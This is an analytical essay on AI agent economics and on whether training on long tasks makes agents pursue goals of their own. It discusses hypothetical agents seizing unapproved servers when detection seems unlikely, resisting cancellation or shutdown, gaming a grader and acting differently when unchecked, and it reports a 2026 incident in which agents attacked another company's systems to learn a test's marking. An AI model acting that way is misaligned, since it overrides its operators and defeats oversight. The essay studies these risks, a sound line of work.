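The size of the market is the reason investors hear most about. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that knowledge workers' labour was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that companies usually estimate their market from product sales or spending on an activity, whereas Anthropic used the economic value of work that AI could perform. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, less than 0.1% of $40 trillion.

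Wages matter even more to a company with Anthropic's financial commitments. It must pay nearly $450 billion by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Cabot Wealth cites an estimate that the whole cybersecurity market is worth $302 billion this year, so Anthropic couldn't plausibly meet its commitments from security tools alone. It needs a large share of software engineering spending or a small share of spending on nearly everything.

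The $40 trillion probably overstates what developers would earn even if agents succeed, and Hindustan Times also notes that it is not a sales forecast. Suppose an agent could do a job that pays $50,000 a year. If several developers sell such agents, competition will push the price towards the cost of running them, perhaps $5,000, and most of the other $45,000 will go to the employer or its customers. Developers could also pursue the same wages with a hundred narrow tools, so the size of the market is a stronger reason to cover many jobs than to build a single system.

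A better argument for the single system is that jobs contain many rare tasks. Suppose a clerk spends half the week on five common tasks, such as sending reminders, and the other half on fifty tasks that each come up once a month or less, such as dealing with a cheque in the wrong currency or a customer's bankruptcy. A vendor could profitably build a tool for each common task, but nobody will build fifty tools that each get used at most twelve times a year. Narrow tools alone could automate at most half the job. A general agent might handle some of the rest, because it doesn't need to have seen each task before.

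Developers also promise that a general worker will spare the buyer a reorganisation. When OpenAI introduced Frontier, its platform for managing agents, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser said that companies lacked a way to use agents as teammates "without the need to rework everything" (Axios, *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*). A buyer of fifty narrow tools has to divide the job into fifty parts, connect them and decide what happens when a case fits none of them. Aschenbrenner hoped that a remote worker would remove this schlep. The promise sells well, although the developers' hiring suggests that they can't yet fully keep it.

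### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for the alternative to one general worker in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could eventually do every task people want done, at a superhuman level, without anyone building a single agent that does them all. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Each service delivers a bounded result using limited time and resources. People use existing services to develop new ones as they need them, so the range of services can grow without limit.

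Drexler started from how engineers make AI systems. They set a task, train a system to do it, test the system and release it. AI can speed up each of those steps. AI then improves AI, but through a research process with many parts and many people, so no system has to rewrite itself or want to become more capable. He also separated the ability to plan from having a stake in the plan. One service can propose strategies, another can look for their faults, and people can choose between them. He thought some services could be agents, provided they worked on a set task.

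Applied to unpaid invoices, his approach would use one service to list the overdue accounts, another to predict which customers will pay without a reminder, and another to draft letters. Ordinary software would pass results between them, and a manager would set the policy. Together the services might collect as much money as a general agent told to keep receivables low. But no single service would have the goal of keeping receivables low, so none would have a reason to try to get around the manager.

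Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (2024), a guide for software developers, similarly recommended finding the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when needed, which may mean not building an agent at all. It contrasted agents with workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps and the model fills in the parts that need language or judgement. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents cost more and their errors can compound. Anthropic makes money by selling tokens, so its advice to customers on using fewer of them is easy to believe.

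Another objection is that developers who picture their product as a human remote worker may give it more independence than its work requires. Firms may make a similar mistake when they shop for AI. A clerk's job combines letters, phone calls and bookkeeping partly because a firm has to hire a whole person and fill that person's week. But what the firm needs is to be paid on time, and it might manage this by charging customers' cards automatically on delivery, so that nobody, human or AI, has to chase them. A manager who only asks for an AI clerk may never consider that option.

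Anthropic's customer case studies give some support to the case for narrow tools. According to Cabot Wealth's description of the case studies in the prospectus, the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb cut the time to answer one kind of research question from two months to five minutes, and Salesforce raised output per software developer by 151% with Claude Code. The gains were small for ordinary office work. PayPal saved each sales employee an average of 45 minutes a week, and the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, saved about an hour and a half per user. Anthropic presumably chose examples that make its products look good, which makes the small gains stronger evidence. But these figures mostly measure help for people who keep their jobs, and may be weak evidence about agents that take on a standing assignment.

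The best revenue figure for a single agent product also comes from one occupation, software development. PitchBook (2026), an investor data provider, put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. Greg Osuri, founder of Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's broad focus had brought it early success but was now "coming back to bite" it, as rivals won over business customers.

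### What the defenders of a general worker can reply

Services need coordination. Suppose a customer disputes a delivery, offers to pay half and asks for longer credit on the next order. The drafting service can write a reply and the prediction service can estimate the risk, but something has to recognise that the credit decision depends on who is right about the delivery. If a person does this, the firm still needs that person, and an AI that did it for every kind of case would itself be a general worker, using the services as its tools.

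Drexler would answer that the coordinator can present options and leave the choice to a manager. This works well for a few large decisions, such as whether to stop selling on credit, but badly for two hundred small ones a day, which would take up all of the manager's time. Which approach is better therefore depends largely on whether the mistakes prevented are worth the human attention required, and that will differ from task to task.

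Products in 2026 combine a general worker with narrow tools. Google's workplace agent creates temporary agents for particular jobs. These agents closely resemble Drexler's services, but a persistent agent with a name and an email address assigns their work. For safety, the number of components matters less than whether any of them still has a standing assignment after the task ends.

Anthropic advised starting simple, but it also recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps. As models improve, an agent may also become the simplest option that works. A firm might spend a month writing a workflow for disputed invoices, with a branch for every kind of dispute, when it could give a capable agent the same instructions it gives a new clerk. The agent would use more tokens than the workflow, but the firm would avoid the month of development.

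The image of a remote worker suits firms because their jobs, budgets and managers are already arranged around people, and they can't redesign everything before buying their first agent. It is also practical because employers have long experience of limiting what an untested employee can do, and Frontier applies that experience to agents. The critics are probably right about the longer run. If firms do reorganise around AI, as Microsoft and Ball expect, they will have less need for software designed to do a clerk's job.

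### When it pays to stop checking

A general worker could still ask for approval at every step. Whether a firm would want this depends on a trade-off, which a small model with invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose an agent does a task correctly with probability *p*. A person can review each task at a cost of *r* and catches every error. If nobody reviews the task, an error costs the firm *L*. The expected loss without review is (1 − *p*)*L*, so dropping the review pays when

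(1 − *p*)*L* < *r*.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and a review costs $10. If an error costs $50, the expected loss is 0.1 × $50 = $5, so the firm saves $5 a task by not checking. If an error costs $500, the expected loss is $50, so the firm should keep paying $10 to avoid it. The firm breaks even when an error costs *r* / (1 − *p*), where *r* is the cost of a review and *p* is the probability that the agent is right. In this example, that is $100.

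| Agent's success rate | Dropping a $10 review pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| 90% | $100 |
| 99% | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $10,000 |

Each tenfold cut in an agent's error rate makes the break-even loss (the loss per error above which a review is worth its cost) ten times larger. Developers can therefore create demand for autonomy by making agents more reliable. They can also reduce the loss from each error, for example with an undo button or a spending limit. Better tools for reviewers reduce the demand for autonomy. If a clear approval screen cuts the cost of a review from $10 to $2, the break-even loss for an agent that is right 90% of the time falls from $100 to $20, and the firm should check more of its work.

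In most jobs, some errors cost much more than others. Suppose an invoice agent that is right 90% of the time sends 100 letters. Ninety are routine, with $50 at stake in each, and 10 go to important customers, with $500 at stake in each.

- Reviewing everything costs 100 × $10 = $1,000.
- Reviewing nothing costs 90 × $5 + 10 × $50 = $950.
- Reviewing only the 10 important letters costs 90 × $5 + 10 × $10 = $550.

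The firm does best with an agent that acts alone on routine letters and asks about the others. Dots and Duet follow this pattern and require approval for only some kinds of action. The saving depends on somebody sorting the letters correctly. Each important letter sorted as routine adds $40 to the expected cost.

Reviewers also miss errors. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. If reviewers catch only a share *q* of the errors, a review is worth *q*(1 − *p*)*L*. For the important letters that is $50 × *q*, so the $10 review no longer pays for itself once reviewers catch fewer than one error in five. A firm could then sensibly stop checking even though its agent is no more reliable and its errors are just as expensive. It might do better to slow the agent down or give it less to do,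 but either would reduce the savings it bought the agent for.

The model also assumes that the firm bears the whole loss. Suppose a $500 error costs the firm only $50 and its customers the other $450. By dropping the $10 review, the firm would save $5 a letter on balance, but the expected loss to the firm and its customers combined would be $50 a letter. The law doesn't yet settle who would pay. According to Franzen, Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deployed it and whether contractual limits on liability would hold. It also warned that a severe enough incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A developer paid by the token earns the same from a letter whether or not anyone reviews it, and sells more tokens if nobody has to stop and read the letters. Unless the developer expects to share the losses, it has a reason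 to favour more autonomy than the firm's customers would choose.

### Where the incentive for autonomy stops

In this model, autonomy is worth money because it saves the cost of supervision. An agent that chose its own goals would save the firm nothing more. If a receivables agent decided to study the history of accounting instead of doing its assigned work, the firm would pay for the tokens and treat the result as an error. Developers therefore have a financial reason to build agents that carry out assigned tasks and standing assignments, the first two grades of goal-directedness, but not agents that choose their own goals, the third grade.

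Under usage-based pricing, a developer earns more when its agent finds more work within an assignment. An agent that notices a forgotten invoice, as the tester's Dot did, pleases its user and uses more tokens. A developer might therefore be tempted to make agents propose new projects a little too often. Users can refuse the proposals, and those who get too many will probably turn the feature off.

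Developers' own research is the hardest case. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. AI research needs a much narrower range of skills than office work, so it gives a developer less reason to make its agents general. But it gives a stronger reason to make them autonomous, because few people are qualified to review the work, which makes *r* high, and a company in a race loses time whenever an agent waits for an answer. An error could cause enormous losses, and people outside the company would bear most of them. The developer would still set the goal, but it may have the most incentive to stop checking its agents' work in AI research, which is where other people would most want it to keep checking.

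Anthropic can legally choose a less profitable course. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. They could keep more checks than would be most profitable, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it has ordered.

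## Does doing long tasks well require goal-directedness?

Developers have little commercial reason to build agents that choose their own goals, but some researchers expect them to end up with such agents anyway. On this view, an agent can't do long tasks well unless it pursues outcomes, and training on many long tasks will lead it to pursue outcomes that nobody assigned. The inference has five links:

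1. Customers pay for long tasks.
2. Long tasks require replanning when something goes wrong.
3. Replanning requires keeping track of an outcome.
4. Training on many such tasks produces a system that pursues outcomes broadly, beyond the tasks people give it.
5. A system that pursues outcomes broadly acquires instrumental aims, such as keeping its access and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal.

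Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system over two weeks. The agent has to copy and check the records, adapt the programs that use them, and switch the staff over on the second Sunday. It finds dates stored in two formats, a nightly report that still writes to the old database, and a disk that fills up on day six. On day nine the manager might cancel the project. The agent's reaction would depend mostly on the last two links, which have the least evidence behind them.

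### Would customers settle for advice?

Firms want the work done, but software that only gives advice might serve them almost as well. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical review of a charity concerned with AI risk, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool. It scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A tool calculates which action would best serve a purpose and reports the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can run the same software as either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable AI could be "extraordinarily useful" as a tool, and far safer than an agent because it would have no motive to trick anyone.

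As a tool, the migration AI would recommend each command and explain its likely effects, and an engineer would run it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2016) objected that people want to be at their destination, not to get good directions. He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less when the other parts take up more of the total time. If the migration takes 400 steps, each needing three minutes of the engineer's attention, plus four hours of computation in total, the engineer's part takes 20 hours and the whole job takes 24. A model ten times as fast would cut the total only to 20.4 hours, whereas an agent working alone would go from four hours to 24 minutes.

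Those figures exaggerate the advantage for this job. Copying the data takes days and the staff need time to test the new system, so the switch would happen on the second Sunday either way. The company saves 20 hours of an engineer's pay and doesn't need somebody awake when the disk fills up at three in the morning.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace suggested that people with good tools might do nearly as well as agents on large, one-off tasks. Having to fetch a calculator matters little to someone making a big financial decision, but someone comparing supermarket prices may not bother to get one. The migration is a large one-off task for the company, but for a contractor that runs hundreds of migrations a year, the 20 hours are the main cost.

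The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first the people chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, the people's own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. An engineer who approves 400 commands could likewise become the weak point. Chess favours Branwen's argument, though, because the program has all the information relevant to the game. The engineer may know things that nobody wrote down, such as that the auditors depend on the nightly report.

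Karnofsky expected people to object that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of competitors. He answered that this called for security measures against reckless launches, which doesn't deny the competitive pressure. The agents already on sale show that the pressure is real. This link also doesn't depend on the AI's motives, since the company is paying to get records into a new database and would pay as much for a script that did it.

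### Why a fixed plan fails

A script would be enough if the engineer could foresee every problem. But suppose 20 problems could arise during the migration, each in one of three forms. A complete script would need a branch for each of the 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) combinations. It is much easier to decide how to handle a problem, such as a full disk, when it happens.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that long plans keep running into unexpected obstacles. A system that changed its target after each one would rarely reach its original target, so the systems that succeed will be those that can overcome whatever obstacle arises and return to their course.

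Some early measurements fit this. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and tests agents on small artificial exercises for each. Scores on a simple adaptability exercise, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The result is preliminary, and the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes success, because better models tend to do better at everything. SWE-bench tasks are also much shorter than a two-week migration.

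Grace doubted that useful behaviour always needs this flexibility. She imagined a system made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes that together tidy a house reliably. It doesn't search for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing pushes it to become more single-minded. She called such systems "weak pseudo-agents". Database vendors could build something similar for standard migrations, with one rule for full disks and another for mixed date formats. It would work until a problem came up that its designers hadn't thought of, such as the nightly report. Long jobs contain many such problems, so a reflex system would have to keep calling the engineer.

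In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith shared some of her caution, although he thinks the risk is serious. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, it was unclear whether the language models of the time planned at all, even though one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning.

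He also considered dividing the planning among several systems, as Drexler proposed. In a migration, one model could propose each step while others predicted whether the step would lose data and judged whether the company would permit it. No single model would have the goal of completing the migration, but the system as a whole would still replan around obstacles.

To replan, the agent or the group of models must track which records it has copied, which checks failed and how many days remain. A project management program tracks the same information without wanting the project to succeed.

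### Does replanning amount to wanting?

Soares used "want" in what he called the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. A chess program wants checkmate because it gets there however its opponent moves. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. On this definition, an agent that completes a difficult migration wanted to complete it. Soares acknowledged that the connection between succeeding at such tasks and having wants seemed almost tautological to him.

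That makes the third link true but less important to the argument. Two agents might both work around every obstacle for nine days. On day ten, the manager replaces the instruction with "restore the old database". One agent starts restoring it just as skillfully, while the other keeps copying records to the new system. Both wanted the migration in Soares's sense, but only the second is a problem. Critics of his post similarly objected that if an AI pursues whatever goal its prompt specifies, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI usually assume they can't.

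Defenders of Soares reply that the first agent does want things, but that its wants happen to be easy to control. They consider it a separate question whether this will remain true of more capable systems. Their reply is reasonable, but it leaves little of the original disagreement. Both sides accept that the agent steers towards an outcome, and disagree about how firmly the outcome is fixed in it.

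Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner is more useful here because it is explicit about what it doesn't require. Such a planner uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to outcomes that score well by some standard. It need not have a single simple objective, plan in every situation, or keep the same objective across circumstances. A system can also count as an agentic planner once someone gives it a task, even if it has no objectives without one. An agent could therefore meet this definition throughout the migration and be indifferent to databases afterwards.

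#### Imitating a good engineer

Perhaps an agent could do the job by reproducing what a competent, obedient engineer would do. Language models learn first from human text, which includes many people who ask before deleting things and stop when told to. Grace described a future in which AI systems behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They would make plans and study the competition, but never attempt anything outlandish for profit, because such behaviour isn't part of the pattern they learned. She added that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

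On this account, deference is as much a part of the agent's behavior as skill is. The agent asks permission before deleting the old database because engineers do, and it doesn't need a further goal to do so.

The best reply is that a good enough imitation of somebody pursuing an outcome also pursues it. If the model copies how an engineer responds to a full disk, it clears the disk, and the records arrive whether or not the model "really" had a goal. Branwen made a version of this point after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. The reply works for the first three links but less well for the last two, because an agent that imitates a deferential engineer would also imitate the engineer's willingness to stop.

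A more practical difficulty for developers of computer-use agents is that skilled people leave few examples of recovering from mistakes. Branwen noted that AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Office agents also go through reinforcement learning, so they no longer learn only by imitation. How much of the deference survives that training is an empirical question.

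People could reward the steps instead of the result. An engineer might review each hour of the agent's work and score it by how sensible it looks, without waiting to see how the migration turns out. The agent would learn to produce work the reviewer approves of, which gives it less reason to pursue an outcome two weeks away. But it might learn to produce work that only looks sensible, and it would probably miss good solutions that the reviewer didn't understand.

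### From one migration to goals in general

An agent that pursued only the outcomes in its instructions would have the first grade of goal-directedness (an assigned task) or the second (a standing assignment). The fourth link in the argument is meant to show why an agent would go beyond these. Soares claimed that an agent trained towards one target may end up wanting other things that went along with it in training. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which once went with having descendants, and then they invented birth control. Soares wrote that he was giving even less argument for this claim than for his first.

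Carlsmith suggested two ways that training might produce AIs that plan. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so the most efficient way to cover them may be to train one general planner in varied environments and then adapt it to each job. Training on almost any difficult task might also produce planning unintentionally, because planning is so useful for solving problems. Carlsmith put more weight on the plain usefulness of planners than on either mechanism. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book that Soares co-wrote, claims more confidently that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

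An invented training run shows what is at issue. Suppose the agent practises on 10,000 simulated migrations, and nobody ever cancels one. Three habits would earn exactly the same reward:

- Do what the current instructions ask.
- Do whatever gets the best score from the program that checks the work.
- Never leave a migration unfinished.

They all earn the same reward in training, so which one the agent learns depends on what is easiest to learn. The company wants only the first. If the developer cancels 500 of the practice migrations and rewards the agent for stopping cleanly, the third habit reduces the agent's reward and should weaken. The second doesn't reduce it, because an agent that works for the score will also stop when stopping is rewarded. That agent might behave differently where it expects no check.

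This shows that the breadth of an agent's goals depends on both the length of its tasks and what its developer puts into training, though it favours neither side in general. Developers have a reason to include cancellations in training, because customers sometimes cancel projects.

Grace's main objection is that economic pressure may not lead to strongly goal-directed AI. She distinguished weak pseudo-agents from utility maximisers, which always choose whatever scores highest on a single consistent measure of how good outcomes are. Only something close to a utility maximiser has reason to control everything that could affect its goal. Companies want enough goal-directedness that they don't have to work out every step themselves. But if strong goal-directedness tends to produce unwelcome surprises, customers will want less of it. For example, a company would look for another supplier if its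 agent switched off the payroll system to finish a migration early.

The argument is convincing for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. Grace conceded that the market would probably still supply more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others. Customers also can't avoid a fault they never see, such as an agent overstepping once in 10,000 migrations or only when it has unusually wide access. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued more broadly that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI x-risk avoids them.

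Some writers expect a system with a few inconsistent goals to make them consistent by itself, and so to move towards maximising. Grace doubted that this would reliably happen. She imagined a system that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and corrects this by rating them equal to pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it now rates bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. She thought such failed corrections were probably rarer than successful ones, but the example shows that a system that corrects its inconsistencies won't necessarily become consistent.

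Across thousands of practice tasks, the agent has to learn to recognise a target and work towards it, but it doesn't have to carry any target over to the next task. Similarly, a contractor who finishes migrating one client's data doesn't go on to migrate other people's.

### Access, servers and the off switch

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a planner reasons to seek the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these things, which Carlsmith repeated, includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. According to Carlsmith, they all give a planner more options. A planner with more options is more likely to find one that achieves its goal.

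Suppose the agent doing the migration has a 60% chance of finishing on time with one server, and a second server would give it another, independent 60% chance. With both, its chance of success is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The agent therefore has a reason to ask for the second server, as a human engineer would.

The agent's incentive to take the server without asking depends on the risk. Suppose the company would notice with probability *c* and end the project. The agent's chance of success is then (1 − *c*) × 84%, which beats 60% as long as *c* is below about 29%. An agent that cared only about the migration would take the server whenever it thought *c* was below that threshold. Planning towards a goal creates this incentive, but an agent that also cared about staying within its permissions might not take the server however low the risk.

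Carlsmith makes the same kind of argument in reply to people who say that humans aren't especially power-hungry. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes too much effort for a small chance of success, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Some evidence comes from very simple systems. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks across the doorway. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramp away first. Both teams learned to control objects even though OpenAI never rewarded them for it. However, it didn't penalise them for it either, whereas a company would object to an agent that locked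 other staff out of a server.

Carlsmith called instrumental convergence an empirical claim. An AI running an electrical grid, he imagined, could do harm by wrongly sending all the power to one town during storms, but never consider seizing more computers to do it better. Training might well produce agents that ignore such plans. He found this hard to rely on, because the agent would have to understand that gaining power would help but consistently leave that out of its planning. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

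Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Without a theorem that covers real agents, the case that they will tend to seek power depends on how particular systems behave.

Deadlines also limit how useful extra resources are to an agent. Grace pointed out that somebody who only wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess training. Similarly, an agent that cares only about a migration due on Sunday has little use for resources that would help it next year, and no use for its login after Sunday. An agent with a standing assignment to keep the database available has no deadline, so access, spare servers and its own continued operation stay useful to it indefinitely. This worry therefore applies more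 to the persistent agents of 2026 than to agents that do one long task, even one that takes several months.

Soares concluded that an agent that excels at removing obstacles but has the wrong target would regard people who try to shut it down as "just another wrench". If the manager cancels the migration on day nine, such an agent would treat the cancellation as an obstacle to remove, much like the full disk.

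A later review of Soares's post listed three ways to avoid the problem. An agent could want both to finish the job and to act with integrity, with the second want strong enough to win when they conflict. Developers could build the agent's wants so that they don't extend to deceiving or resisting people. Or they could keep people in the loop and not build autonomous agents for long tasks. The products described so far rely mostly on the first approach, with some human approval. That may be enough, but a developer has to show it by testing, because an agent that completes the migration and one that would resist its cancellation can look identical for the first eight days.

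The agent needs to know which access the migration requires and when that access expires, but it doesn't need to prefer having the access after the work is over.

### A scientist with a loop around it

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a way to get much of the benefit of advanced AI without agents. Their "Scientist AI" would help people understand and predict the world without acting in it. They intend it partly as a research tool for building still smarter AI, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

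They proposed several methods to keep agency from developing unintentionally. One is to train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, so it gets no reward for changing anything there. Another is to restrict it to counterfactual queries, about what would be true in a hypothetical case. If nobody reads the answer in that hypothetical case, the system can't make its prediction come true by influencing the reader.

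A company could use such a system during its migration to learn which records are most likely to get corrupted, why a check failed, and how likely a given command is to lose data. The system could also assess commands proposed by an ordinary agent. But it couldn't carry out the migration itself. An engineer would still spend the 20 hours reading recommendations and running commands, and nobody would deal with the disk at three in the morning. Bengio and his colleagues are therefore asking developers to give up much of the labour market, or at least the part that pays for unattended work.

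Branwen would also expect the Scientist AI to be less intelligent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose the company has a million customer records sorted by date, and the date format changed partway through. A system that can choose which record to look at next can start in the middle, see which side the change is on, and keep halving the range until it finds the exact place, which takes about 20 looks. A system that receives randomly chosen records may need to see a large fraction of the million.

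The advantage is real, but it gives little support to the rest of the inference. Halving a range is a procedure taught in introductory programming, and it raises no concerns about goals. Branwen counts many things as agency, including a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process and the selection of examples for training. A system could do all of these without having the migration's success as a goal. Karnofsky had also allowed for this case, suggesting that a tool could report what further data it needs or use a small set of safe, predetermined ways to collect it. People could then relax the restrictions one field at a time as they gained experience.

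Events have supported Branwen's economic argument more than his argument about intelligence. Developers made models generally capable mostly by training them to predict fixed collections of text, which is close to his description of a tool. They then used reinforcement learning and a harness to turn these models into agents, because customers wanted agents.

Somebody could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent in an afternoon, by putting it in a loop like Codex's and asking at each round which command is most likely to lead to a completed migration. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI might even suggest this itself. If the company asks for the most effective plan and the AI is its most capable resource, the best plan may be to let the AI do the work.

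The resulting system is an agent by any definition used here. It replans when the disk is full and keeps working towards migrating the database. But its goal is a line in the outer program, which an engineer can read, change or delete, and the model inside has never been rewarded for finishing a task. If the manager cancels the project and the engineer stops the program, there is no obvious part of the system that would resist the shutdown. A loop around a Scientist AI therefore satisfies the first three links of the inference without giving any reason to expect the fourth. It could still do serious harm if someone gave it a dangerous goal, or a careless one that the model follows too literally.

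This favours the proposal if it can be built, but it also limits it, because safety would depend on nobody training the looped system on its results. A contractor with records of hundreds of completed migrations would have the data needed for that training and a good commercial reason to do it.

### Which links hold

The inference seems persuasive largely because "goal-directed" changes meaning halfway through. Long tasks require an agent to steer towards an outcome while it has the task. Instrumental aims become dangerous when the agent keeps pursuing an outcome after people withdraw it, or pursues one they never asked for. Only the fourth link in the argument connects these two senses, and it is a claim about how training generalises.

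| Link | Standing | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay for long tasks | Well supported | Products and prices; advice competes best on large one-off jobs |
| Long tasks require replanning | Well supported where surprises are common | Whether designers can foresee the obstacles |
| Replanning requires tracking an outcome | Depends on the definition | Nearly a tautology for the whole system in Soares's sense; open for the model inside it |
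| Training makes the pursuit broad | Empirical and unsettled | What the developer rewards, and what agents do when the task ends or changes |
| Broad pursuit brings instrumental aims | Plausible in theory, empirical in practice | The agent's other aims, its time frame and its chance of getting away with it |

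## How goal-directed are the agents in practice, and did the plans change after the 2026 incidents?

Whether training on long tasks gives agents goals of their own is an empirical question. In small, controlled tests, researchers have mostly found that models pursue goals less single-mindedly than their abilities would allow. But in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers, mainly to learn how a test would be marked. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed some of their training. Both still sell agents that take standing assignments, and OpenAI still plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

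### Scoring a mouse's interest in cheese

One way to measure goal-directedness is to ask whether assuming a system has a goal helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but makes mistakes gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8. MEG is the second observer's average advantage, in natural logarithms:

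MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that runs at random scores 0. "Maximum entropy" means that the second observer assumes the mouse has a certain level of success at getting cheese and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible.

A system that can't affect an outcome always scores zero for it, which seems right. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The score adds up over decisions, so an erratic agent on a long task can outscore a perfect one on a short task. Ten perfect choices between two options give 6.9, while a hundred choices that are right 80% of the time give 19. Scores are therefore best compared within a single task.

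The difficulty with office agents is deciding which goals to test. Suppose an agent moves a firm's records to a new database and a program checks its work. MEG can distinguish the goal of moving the records from the goal of passing the check only where the agent could pass without moving the records, because otherwise both goals predict the same actions.

### Unused abilities and useless keys

A low MEG score could mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it can't see well. To tell these apart, Everitt and colleagues compare a model's result with what its separate abilities would allow. In one task, harder than the two-block tower described in the opening section, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status message had the same chance of arriving with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.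 No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to order but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its score was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four main tasks. Most also kept their places in a test of persistence, where a tower of blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. A lack of it can look like laziness. For example, in one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

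These tests cover only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that developers may also train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A model that appears to pursue the assigned goal only weakly may be pursuing one it learned in training.

More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, as it navigated grid mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

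The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. In a maze with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against 76%). This looks like a small-scale example of a model treating a means as a goal in itself. A simpler explanation is that the model picked up keys because the prompt explained what they are for.

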